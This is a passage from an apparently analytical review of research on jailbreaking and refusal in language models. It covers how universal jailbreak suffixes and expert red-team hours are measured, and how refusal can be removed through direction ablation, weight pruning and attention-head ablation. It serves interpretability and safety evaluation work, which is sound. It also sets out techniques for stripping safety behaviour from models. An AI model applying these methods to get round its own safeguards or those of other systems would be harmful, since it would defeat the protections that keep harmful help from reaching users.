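Researchers can count the optimization steps an automated search takes before a suffix passes the threshold. They can also run many searches and report the *yield*, the share of searches that produce a universal suffix. If A, B, C and D came from four separate searches, the yield is one in four at a threshold of 80% and three in four at 40%. With a yield of one in four, an attacker needs four searches on average to find a universal suffix.

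The computation in each search step grows with the number of requests, so testing a candidate on 25 requests takes 25 times as much computation as testing it on one. Suppose every search runs for 500 steps. Tailored suffixes for 100 requests then need 50,000 rounds of testing, and a single universal suffix fitted to 25 requests needs 12,500. The universal search uses a quarter as much computation in total, but its one suffix gets 25 times as much as any tailored suffix. Researchers who want equal search budgets have to decide whether to equalize total computation or computation per suffix, and the choice could easily change which attack looks stronger.

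Yield is most informative when the search doesn't optimize for universality. A program that runs for thousands of steps to fit a suffix to 25 requests may find a rare input that happens to work on all of them. It is more informative if suffixes fitted to one request often work on hundreds of others, as some from Ben-Tov's team did, because nothing in the search favored that result.

Low yield is harder to interpret. The model may have no common weakness, or the search may keep getting stuck because it can only swap whole tokens. If a better search program raises the yield on an unchanged model, the earlier low yield was mostly due to the limits of the first program.

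### Baselines and random suffixes

Models sometimes answer harmful requests without any attack. The AI news site Data Phoenix describes an early round of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models complied with 8 to 28% of harmful queries asked plainly. A suffix with a 30% success rate on such a model may therefore have had very little effect.

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests unaided and 44 with a suffix, including the original 20. The raw score is 44%, but the suffix has reversed only 24 of the 80 refusals, or 30%. If a random string of the same length reverses 8 of the 80, or 10%, the optimized suffix gains only 20 percentage points over it. The random string serves the same purpose as random perturbations in tests on images. Shuffling the tokens of the successful suffix is a stricter control because it changes only their order.

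Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so two universality scores are also comparable only if they were measured with the same number of attempts. If a suffix has a 20% chance of working each time and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. In the tests that Data Phoenix describes, attacks with a single attempt got compliance rates of 56 to 100%, and attacks with five attempts came close to 100%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports its test with adaptive attackers by number of attempts, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

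### What the judge counts as success

The judge that takes the least compute is a program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help" and counts every reply without one as a success. But a model can avoid those phrases without giving harmful help. It may ask what the gibberish in the prompt means, change the subject, or agree to the request and produce something useless.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose suffix D in the invented example confuses the model, which comments on the strange text in four of its five replies. D would score 100% with a phrase-matching judge, the best of the four suffixes, but 20% with a judge that checks for harmful help, the worst of the four. If researchers then compared activations under "successful" and "unsuccessful" suffixes, they would be studying confusion as much as refusal.

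One remedy is to check apparent successes again. Franco (2026) ran four families of jailbreak on two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 distinct harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three judge models then reassessed every apparent success, and only the confirmed ones counted. This removes many false successes, but it can't recover real ones that the first judge missed, and the judge models may all make the same mistakes.

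A stricter standard isn't always better for studying refusal. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks rates them partly by how far they take attackers beyond the tools they already have. In one of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. This difference in scores makes sense for judging danger, but what happened inside the model is the same in both cases.

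A model also needs competence to give harmful help. If a suffix switches off refusal in a small model but the model's instructions for a weapon are useless, a strict judge will count the attack as a failure even though the model tried to comply. For questions about localization, it would be better to sort replies into refusals, attempts to help, and everything else, and to rate the quality of the help separately. Even these categories blur when replies comply to different degrees. BioTIER, a test that the biosecurity group SecureBio ran on Astra, counts a reply as a "soft" refusal when a panel of judge models finds that it doesn't substantively answer the prompt.

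### Expert hours on deployed systems

Outside testers usually can't run an automated token search on a commercial system as they can on an open model. Instead, they tend to report how long a skilled person takes to find a universal jailbreak. "Universal" is used more loosely here, to mean that the strategy works across many requests.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes of expert time on the first and more than 7 hours on the second, roughly a fortyfold increase. The time on the first system was spent finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the second system required a new one. The gap therefore depends partly on which attacks other people had already published.

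The time also varies with the type of request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about 5 hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The time depends on who the experts are, what they have tried before and how much access they have.

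The main later figure is from 2026, when AISI spent six hours developing a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity query that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version resisted the attack. The six hours for cybersecurity and the earlier seven hours for biology don't show a trend, because the model and the type of misuse both differ.

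For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported computation instead of expert time. In one part of its automated testing, OpenAI spent an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours running the model under attack, excluding the models that wrote the attacks. The searches found some new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed. Without the number of distinct jailbreaks found per GPU-hour, readers can't tell from this total how hard the jailbreaks were to find. Automation may soon make expert hours obsolete as a measure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

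### Why these numbers describe a whole system

UK AISI explains the gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes by noting that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one category of misuse. Davies also mentions additional training as a possible source of robustness, so part of the gap could still come from the model itself. We can't work out the size of that part from the times alone, so the gap isn't enough to show that the model has a separate, stronger refusal mechanism for biology.

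Two systems can look almost equally secure from outside even though one model usually complies with an attack and the other usually refuses, because a separate filter may block the harmful replies. Suppose the first model complies 90% of the time and its filter lets through 5% of the harmful replies, while the second complies 10% of the time and its filter lets through half. If each filter acts independently of its model, the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time on the first system and 5% on the second.

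OpenAI reports a real case of the first kind. Expert testers got GPT-5.5 itself to fail on biological requests, but a separate classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks, so the complete system blocked them. Those jailbreaks count as successful only if the model is evaluated on its own.

Some external safeguards change which model replies. Anthropic reports that when its classifiers detect cybersecurity use, the older Opus 4.8 replies instead of Fable 5. A tester who doesn't notice the switch could attribute one model's refusals to the other. According to the news site SecurityWeek, when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

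Account monitoring can also change the system while someone is testing it. OpenAI may suspend an account that shows signs of misuse. For accounts the company considers high-risk, its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting in which the model refuses a wider range of requests. A suffix that worked on Monday could fail on Tuesday because the tester's account had been flagged. Hours spent avoiding detection would also count toward the total, although they are unrelated to how the model represents harm.

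Testers can reduce these problems by switching off the other layers. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its systems with some mitigations and enforcement disabled, so that testers could probe the parts separately. Anthropic has also released one model in two configurations, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as having different levels of safeguards. Running the same attack on both would give a rough estimate of how much resistance the additional safeguards provide.

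OpenAI also tests its models directly, without the production safeguards. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol's low figure partly reflects how OpenAI built the test. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognize familiar attacks. The rates describe the model itself, but they aren't universality scores because they cover a mixed set of prompts. OpenAI says it mainly strengthened the surrounding system for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra. Both changes could add hours to an outside expert's search for a universal attack, but only the second would alter the mechanism that interpretability researchers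 are trying to find.

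## How much of refusal runs through a single direction?

Anyone who can download a model's weights can change its activations directly, without searching for a suffix. Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from the activations of 13 open chat models, which then answered most of the harmful requests they had been refusing. This is the main evidence that refusal is localized in very few dimensions. Its strength depends on how the team chose the direction and what else the models lost with it.

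### Finding and removing the direction

Researchers can compute a refusal direction at many places in a model. Arditi and colleagues computed one at every layer and every template token:

r = μ − ν

Here μ is the average activation over the harmful requests at one layer and position, and ν is the average over the harmless ones. A model with 32 layers and five template tokens would give 160 candidate vectors, one per layer and token. The team tested each candidate on 32 further harmful requests and 32 harmless ones. They kept the vector that best stopped refusals when they removed it and caused refusals when they added it, as long as it changed little else. Because they selected the vector this way, its success on fresh requests shows that at least one such vector exists, but not that the other candidates would have worked.

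To ablate the direction, they replaced every activation x with

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The product r̂ · x is a single number that measures how far the activation extends along the direction. With only two dimensions, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10), the product is 11 and the new activation is (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along r̂. The team did this at every layer and every token position, so that no later component could write the direction back in.

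The simpler addition test replaces x with x + r at all token positions, but only in the layer that r came from. Every request gets the same shift, whereas ablation removes however much of the direction each request has.

The 13 models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Some had learned to refuse through preference training and others through fine-tuning alone. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and very few of 100 harmless ones. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and a separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, classified many of the new replies as unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The effect of ablation can depend on the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model. In a separate comparison, ablation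 produced harmful answers from Llama 2 7B about 80% of the time without the system prompt and 23% of the time with it.

Ablation removed refusal without broadly damaging the models. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods and on which the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

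### What does the direction represent?

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and warn that "refusal direction" is only a name for what the vector does. The vector might represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for. Their method can't settle this, because the models refused almost all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones. The difference between the two groups' average activations therefore mixes whatever recognizes harm with whatever produces the refusal.

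Mistaken refusals can help test whether the usual direction represents the act of refusing. If it does, comparing harmless requests that a model refused with harmless requests it answered should recover the same direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Gemma 2 9B in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. The two directions had a cosine of about 0.10, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The direction from mistaken refusals varied somewhat more from sample to sample, but not nearly enough to explain such a low cosine. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations on mistakenly refused requests spread over more dimensions than activations on harmful ones.

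So the standard direction probably has more to do with the perceived harm of a request than with refusing in general. That would also explain why Gemma 7B called yoga dangerous when Arditi's team added the direction.

### Necessary, sufficient and the only mechanism

A direction can be both *necessary* for refusal (the ablation test) and *sufficient* for it (the addition test) without being the *only mechanism*.

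Suppose a model refuses when its activations along two perpendicular directions add up to more than 4. Harmless requests produce 0 along both directions, and harmful requests produce 3 along both, for a total of 6. If we ablate either direction, the total for a harmful request falls to 3 and the model complies. If we add 5 along either direction to a harmless request, the model refuses. Each direction is therefore necessary and sufficient for refusal, even though the model uses two.

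If the threshold were 2 instead of 4, ablating one direction would leave a total of 3, and the model would still refuse. Each direction would then be sufficient for refusal but not necessary, which is the redundant case.

Ablating the difference between the averages removes both readings at once, as with the redundant detectors in the toy model, so a researcher who tested only that vector would find that a single direction completely controls refusal. One direction can therefore be enough to control refusal even when refusal occupies several dimensions.

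With the threshold at 4, every direction between the original two also passes both tests. Ablating any of them leaves a total between 0 and 3. The model therefore has a continuous range of refusal directions, even though it computes only one sum.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for fans of directions like this in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random vector, rather than averaging activations, and repeatedly adjusted it toward three goals: ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged.

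Ablating single vectors found this way did less damage than ablating average differences. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 on TruthfulQA normally, 51.4 after ablation of the optimized vector, and 47.8 after ablation of the average difference. Some of the harm to truthfulness in the earlier experiment therefore came from using an imprecise direction.

The team then searched for several perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N at once, such that every mixture of them would also control refusal:

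λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

This set of mixtures is a *concept cone*. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would push toward compliance along one vector while the others pushed toward refusal. To test a cone, the team drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone got worse, and this happened faster in small models than in large ones. The largest Qwen model has 5,120 dimensions in its residual stream and the smallest has 1,536, so the larger one may have more room for these directions.

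A single mechanism can also produce a cone, as in the model with two readings, so finding a cone doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms. But a single mechanism becomes a less plausible explanation as the cone gains dimensions. If five perpendicular directions contributed equally to one sum, ablating one would remove only a fifth of it, and the model would comply only if it had been refusing by a narrow margin.

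Ablating one direction can also have a large effect by weakening other refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the average difference. Ablating this direction weakened the average difference in later layers, and ablating the average difference weakened this direction there too. Later layers compute new values from earlier ones, so directions that are perpendicular in one layer can still affect each other in later layers.

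The team therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*. Two directions λ and μ are independent in this sense if ablating μ doesn't change how strongly the activations express λ at any layer:

cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. They found several directions that nearly satisfied this, each independent of the average difference and of all the directions before it. Each new one was a weaker attack than the last, but they all beat random vectors. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together raised the attack success rate with every direction added, and from four onward the set did better than the average difference alone. Combining average differences from several layers brought no such improvement.

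Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results are good evidence that several separate signals contribute to refusal, but weaker evidence that the model makes several separate decisions. If the two readings from the toy example were part of an activation with thousands of other dimensions, they would pass the independence test while still being added into a single sum. Ablating both would also work better than ablating one.

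The model might also never use an optimized direction on real text. The team checked this for the first of their independent directions by searching for suffixes that suppressed it. The suffixes they found succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. However, the team optimized all the directions toward the same target replies, which they had produced by ablating the average difference, so the search may have missed mechanisms that behave differently.

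### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six were about safety or content policy, two were about the model's limitations, two were about missing or uncertain information, and one covered mistaken refusals.

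In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions from different samples of the same kind of request had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences between kinds of request.

Steering along the directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The team built a test set on which the unsteered models refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised both rates above 90%. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The comparison is a little generous, because differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. In Qwen 7B, however, steering along the direction for incomplete requests left the refusal rate on harmful requests unchanged at 50%.

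The directions differed more in the wording they produced. Steering Gemma along the direction for unsupported requests always produced claims of inability, while the direction for unqualified professional advice always produced objections about safety or ethics. Llama 3 8B was less consistent, and its direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals.

Ablation gave different results. The table shows the share of refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing after Joad and colleagues ablated one direction. The last row is for a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

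| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Geometry accounts for part of the gap between the mixture and the rest. A direction from a broad mixture of prompts keeps what the kinds of refusal have in common and averages away much of what differs. Suppose every pair of the 11 directions has a cosine of 0.5. Ablating one direction removes a quarter of the component along any other, because the share removed is the square of the cosine. The average of the 11 has a cosine of about 0.74 with each, so ablating it removes about 55%.

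The very low figures deserve some caution. Arditi's team also used ordinary harmful requests, and their directions worked. Joad and colleagues report elsewhere in their paper that ablating the safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse, while 30 to 50% of other refusals remained. That is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% figure for Gemma. Both tests support the finding that intervening on a direction from one kind of refusal can leave other kinds partly intact.

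The team looked for what the 11 directions share using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large learned set. For each kind of refusal, they listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. In the middle layer they studied, 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. The less widely shared features matched particular styles or topics, such as legal disclaimers. The overlap suggests that the directions are different mixtures of largely the same features, although 1,000 is a loose cutoff, given that ten features were enough to steer the model.

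Some of the ingredients of refusal are separable. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests and on requests for its own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?" The model initially refused every request. Removing 250 features linked to harm lowered refusals of harmful requests to 55% but left refusals of requests for instructions at 100%. Removing 250 features linked to questions about the model itself lowered refusals of requests for instructions to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. Separate detectors would produce this pattern in the toy model. But most of the refusals lost in the second case became evasive answers, and the model revealed little more than before. The experiment also used only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind.

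In a second experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the average harmful-minus-harmless difference while the model was refusing to answer questions about itself. The model kept refusing, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. One vector can evidently affect both whether a model refuses and the reason it gives. Khindkar and Povarova also interpret the standard direction as a mixture of components for different kinds of refusal, because its cosine similarity with their harm direction was only 0.68. That argument is weak because both vectors came from the same kinds of prompts, and with ten examples of each kind in 3,584 dimensions, two methods could easily choose different directions.

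### One direction in many languages

Translation provides another test because it changes a request's tokens but keeps its meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 other languages. They computed the refusal direction from the English requests alone, ablated it, and tested each model on 572 harmful requests per language. Compliance rose substantially in every language.

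Ablating a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai requests, like ablating the English one, raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The directions from different languages were nearly parallel, so ablating one came close to ablating them all.

The exception was Yoruba, in which the models often complied without any intervention. Gemma answered 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English. Ablating the English direction raised the Yoruba figure to 87%, and adding it lowered the figure only to 28%. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters in English but overlapped more in the other languages they examined. Harmful requests that the models did not refuse tended to lie between the clusters.

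Refusal may therefore fail at a step before the shared direction. *Minionese* followed up by testing 18 languages and found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of translated harmful requests in languages with the most training data, such as Spanish, and with over 70% in languages with much less, such as Swahili or Zulu. In the middle group, which included Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's activations. The model had information about the harm, but too little of it reached the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier did little better than chance in the late layers.

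A model could therefore have a shared direction for refusal but separate and uneven ways of recognizing harm. The experiment also can't show whether different harms share a detector, because it used the same topics in every language. A model might detect malware with one mechanism and fraud with another, and each might work equally well in German and Thai.

### Newer models and models that reason

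Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the ablation on a more varied group of models by removing one direction from the weights of a single layer. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo 3 7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1 8B.

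Llama also became worse at judging whether actions were right or wrong. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions hardly affected it. This suggests that the direction in Llama carries moral information that the model uses for other purposes. Wang's team still removed nearly all refusal from the same model by ablating one direction at every layer, so refusal in Llama can be controlled along a single direction. The method matters even within one model. When Reblitz-Richardson projected the direction out of OLMo's activations at one layer instead of editing the weights, the model's decision changed on half of 100 harmful requests, and twice as many of the changes were toward refusal as toward compliance.

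Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer open models, including Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4, and found that after direction-based removal, the newer models retained anywhere from 1 percentage point less refusal to 37 points more than the older ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mapped a refusal direction from a transformer into a state-space model, which has no attention heads, and found that it controlled refusal there too.

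One possible reason so many models rely on so few dimensions is that refusals are repetitive. In a case study of OLMo 2 1B, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction to training on replies that nearly all begin the same way. More varied openings spread the changes from training over more dimensions and could make refusal harder to ablate. If this holds for larger models, the single direction is partly a product of the training data, and developers could change it.

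The amount of ablation needed to stop a model from refusing also depends on whether it is conversing or using tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gradually removed the same direction from models in both settings. On the same prompts, refusals to use a tool usually disappeared with less ablation than refusals in conversation, which often persisted. A direction can therefore be necessary for refusal in one setting but not in another, even within one model.

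Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, have given mixed results. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that ablating one direction in Qwen3 14B raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. However, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that controlled refusal in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The best candidate taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals. Another, averaged over the chain of thought, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent.

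A likely reason is that the written reasoning stores part of the decision. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this on a version of Llama 8B that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1. They took 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and steered its activations toward compliance:

| Chain of thought | Steering | Compliance |
|---|---|---:|
| Original, written without steering | yes | 39% |
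| None | yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | no | 48% |

When steered with its original reasoning in place, the model mostly kept refusing, because its reasons for refusing were still in the text. When it wrote new reasoning under steering, it almost always complied. Without further steering, the new reasoning still led it to comply about half the time. Refusal in this model is partly redundant because both the activations and the written reasoning carry the decision, but a single intervention can change both if it starts early enough.

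Yang and colleagues steered every request with the same vector, so their intervention is in effect a universal attack on the activations. The 94% figure is the better comparison for a suffix, because a suffix is also in place before the model begins to reason. A researcher who tested the same direction only after the reasoning was finished could underestimate its effect, measuring 39% instead of 94%.

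## Which layers, components and weights does refusal depend on?

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so refusal can depend on a single direction that several layers contribute to. To find out which parts of the model matter, researchers have to remove or replace them.

### Layers

A small 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' experiment tested whether refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depends on one layer. It computed a separate refusal direction for each of the model's 32 layers and found that ablating a single layer had the most effect at layer 12. It then compared three ablations on 100 harmful requests:

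| Direction removed | Where | Compliance |
|---|---|---:|
| Layer 12's | every layer | 97% |
| Each layer's own | every layer | 97% |
| Each layer's own | every layer except 12 | 98% |

Leaving layer 12 out of the intervention made no difference, although it should have preserved some refusals if that layer carried something the others lacked. The signal is therefore redundant across layers, in the sense that an intervention can remove it without changing the layer where it is strongest.

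This is a weaker form of redundancy than having several layers that can each produce refusal alone. Whatever layer 12 adds to the residual stream is usually still there at layer 13, so the signal can appear at many layers even if only a few compute it. To show that a single layer can produce refusal alone, researchers would have to ablate the direction everywhere, restore it at that layer, and check whether the model refuses again. The compliance rates are also too close to 100% to reveal small differences. A finer refusal measure, based on the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, fell to −3.67 when layer 12's direction was removed everywhere, but only to about −1 in the other two tests.

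The result covers one model and was scored with a keyword list. The few replies still counted as refusals had complied but contained a word such as "cannot" in passing. Keyword scoring can also overstate compliance. When Khindkar and Povarova removed 250 features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, formal refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75%. Most of the lost refusals became deflections, which keyword scoring could easily count as compliance.

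In other measurements, refusal is also spread over many layers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the tendency to open with a refusal builds up between layers 11 and 25 in Llama 3.1 8B, and between layers 16 and 35 in Qwen3 8B. In both models, the refusal direction peaks at the first of those layers. Later layers may mostly turn an early signal into words, since the layer-31 features in Gemma related to apologies and safety warnings. This would also help explain why Llama 3.1 8B still refused about half of harmful requests after Reblitz-Richardson removed a direction from the weights of one layer.

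The best layer for an intervention can change with the prompt, too. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to restore refusal when a role-play scenario surrounds a harmful request. The intervention adds back the activation difference that the scenario suppresses, at the start of the assistant's turn. Doing this at layer 17 raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points for one scenario but only 0.2 points for a military scenario, so even a single model may not have a fixed "refusal layer". The most effective layers also differed between models.

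### Transplanting weights

Another way to locate refusal is to ask which weights safety training changed. *Localizing Safety Alignment*, from August 2026, used two pairs of models, each made up of a safety-trained model and a counterpart with the same architecture but no safety training. The team copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the counterpart and counted how many harmful prompts the resulting hybrid refused. They used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so a hybrid should refuse nearly all of them if every weight is copied and almost none if no weights are.

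The largest test used 100 such prompts and a 28-layer pair built on Qwen. It also used 100 harmless prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused.

| Weights transplanted | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| All attention | 8 | 2 |
| All MLPs | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLPs in layers 8 to 11 | 13 | 1 |

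The MLPs clearly carried over more refusal than attention did, but in this architecture they also hold about seven times as many weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

Neither half of the network was enough on its own. Even if the two halves had restored refusal on prompts that didn't overlap, they would have covered only 68 of the 100. At least 32 refusals therefore appeared to need weights from both halves, though chance variation in the replies may explain some of them.

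The evidence for layers 8 to 11 is weaker than it first appears. The team divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that produced the most refusals. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered both model pairs and three collections of prompts. But in the 100-prompt test they produced 13 refusals, while layers 20 to 23 produced 11. In the other pair, built on Llama 3.1 8B, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30 on the three collections. Where they produced none, neither did any other block, and the team broke the tie by counting other safe replies.

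Combinations of blocks had much larger effects. Adding layers 16 to 19 to layers 8 to 11 raised refusals from 13 to 29, although layers 16 to 19 alone produced no more than 7. We would expect this if the blocks contribute to a common signal that must pass a threshold before the model refuses. Refusals reached 64 with six of the seven blocks and fell to 61 with all seven, but a drop that small could be due to chance. A smaller test showed a larger drop, from 24 to 19 refusals out of 30.

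The share of refusals that the MLPs restored also depended on the prompts. On the three prompt collections, the full set of MLPs restored 63%, 57% and 90% of refusals in the Qwen pair, and 70%, 13% and 57% in the Llama pair.

### Pruning weights

Earlier work started from a finished chat model and looked for weights it couldn't refuse without. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight w in Llama 2 7B Chat by

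I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

Here L measures how poorly the model predicts a given reply, and the score estimates how much L would change if w were set to zero. The team computed one set of scores on refusals and another on ordinary helpful replies. Deleting the weights that scored highest on refusals destroyed refusal, but it also cut the model's average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. The team therefore deleted only weights that scored high on refusals but not on ordinary replies. These made up fewer than 3% of all weights, and deleting them brought the attack success rate close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 50%.

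Wei and colleagues also broke each weight matrix into 4,096 *ranks*, simple components that each write along one direction. Removing fewer than 100 of them, chosen to avoid directions that ordinary replies use, had a similar effect. In one setting the model stopped refusing 71% of plain harmful requests and kept its full accuracy.

How well a component's activations revealed harmfulness was a poor guide to its importance for refusal. For over half of the model's 1,024 attention heads, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones more than 95% of the time using that head's activations alone. Yet deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers removed refusal less cleanly than deleting the selected weights, a sparse set that refusal depended on.

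Freezing the weights most important for safety didn't protect refusal from further training. The team trained the model on 100 harmless examples, which is known to weaken refusal, and the attack success rate rose to 94% whether they had frozen none of the weights or 48% of them. Training can evidently weaken refusal by changing weights that the pruning test didn't identify.

In October 2026, Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, applied a similar method to the same model and asked which kinds of matrix held the important weights. The most prominent was the *down-projection*, the matrix through which an MLP writes its result to the residual stream:

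| Matrices pruned | Share of the model's weights | Attack success rate | General accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |
| All in MLPs | 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| Down-projection | 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| Attention output | 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |

The unmodified model's accuracy was 52.2%. Attention output matrices and down-projections both write to the residual stream, so these results are consistent with many components contributing to a common signal there. They don't show that down-projection weights are individually more important, because Karamat and Chamon deleted nearly five times as many of them. Even 0.19% of this model is about 13 million weights. Karamat and Chamon leave a comparison with random weights to future work, and they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

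Refusal also depends on small groups of MLP activations in larger models. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that ablating 0.1% of them lowered refusals from 86% to 18% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 78% to 8% in Qwen 2.5 72B. In Qwen 2.5 3B, however, refusals fell only from 90% to 58%. A judge model's ratings of how harmful and compliant the replies were rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models. Many of the replies that weren't refusals may therefore have given little help.

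### Attention heads

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an aligned model stayed nearly as safe when its attention weights were replaced with those of its base model. This doesn't show that attention hardly matters for refusal, because a transplant can only reveal weights that safety training changed. Refusal may also use components that were already in place before that training.

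They also searched Llama 2 7B Chat for attention heads that refusal depends on, using two kinds of ablation. One flattens a head's attention, so that it takes information equally from every earlier token instead of mostly from the relevant ones. Flattening the same single head for every request raised the attack success rate by about 60 percentage points on two collections of harmful requests. That head contains about 0.006% of the model's weights.

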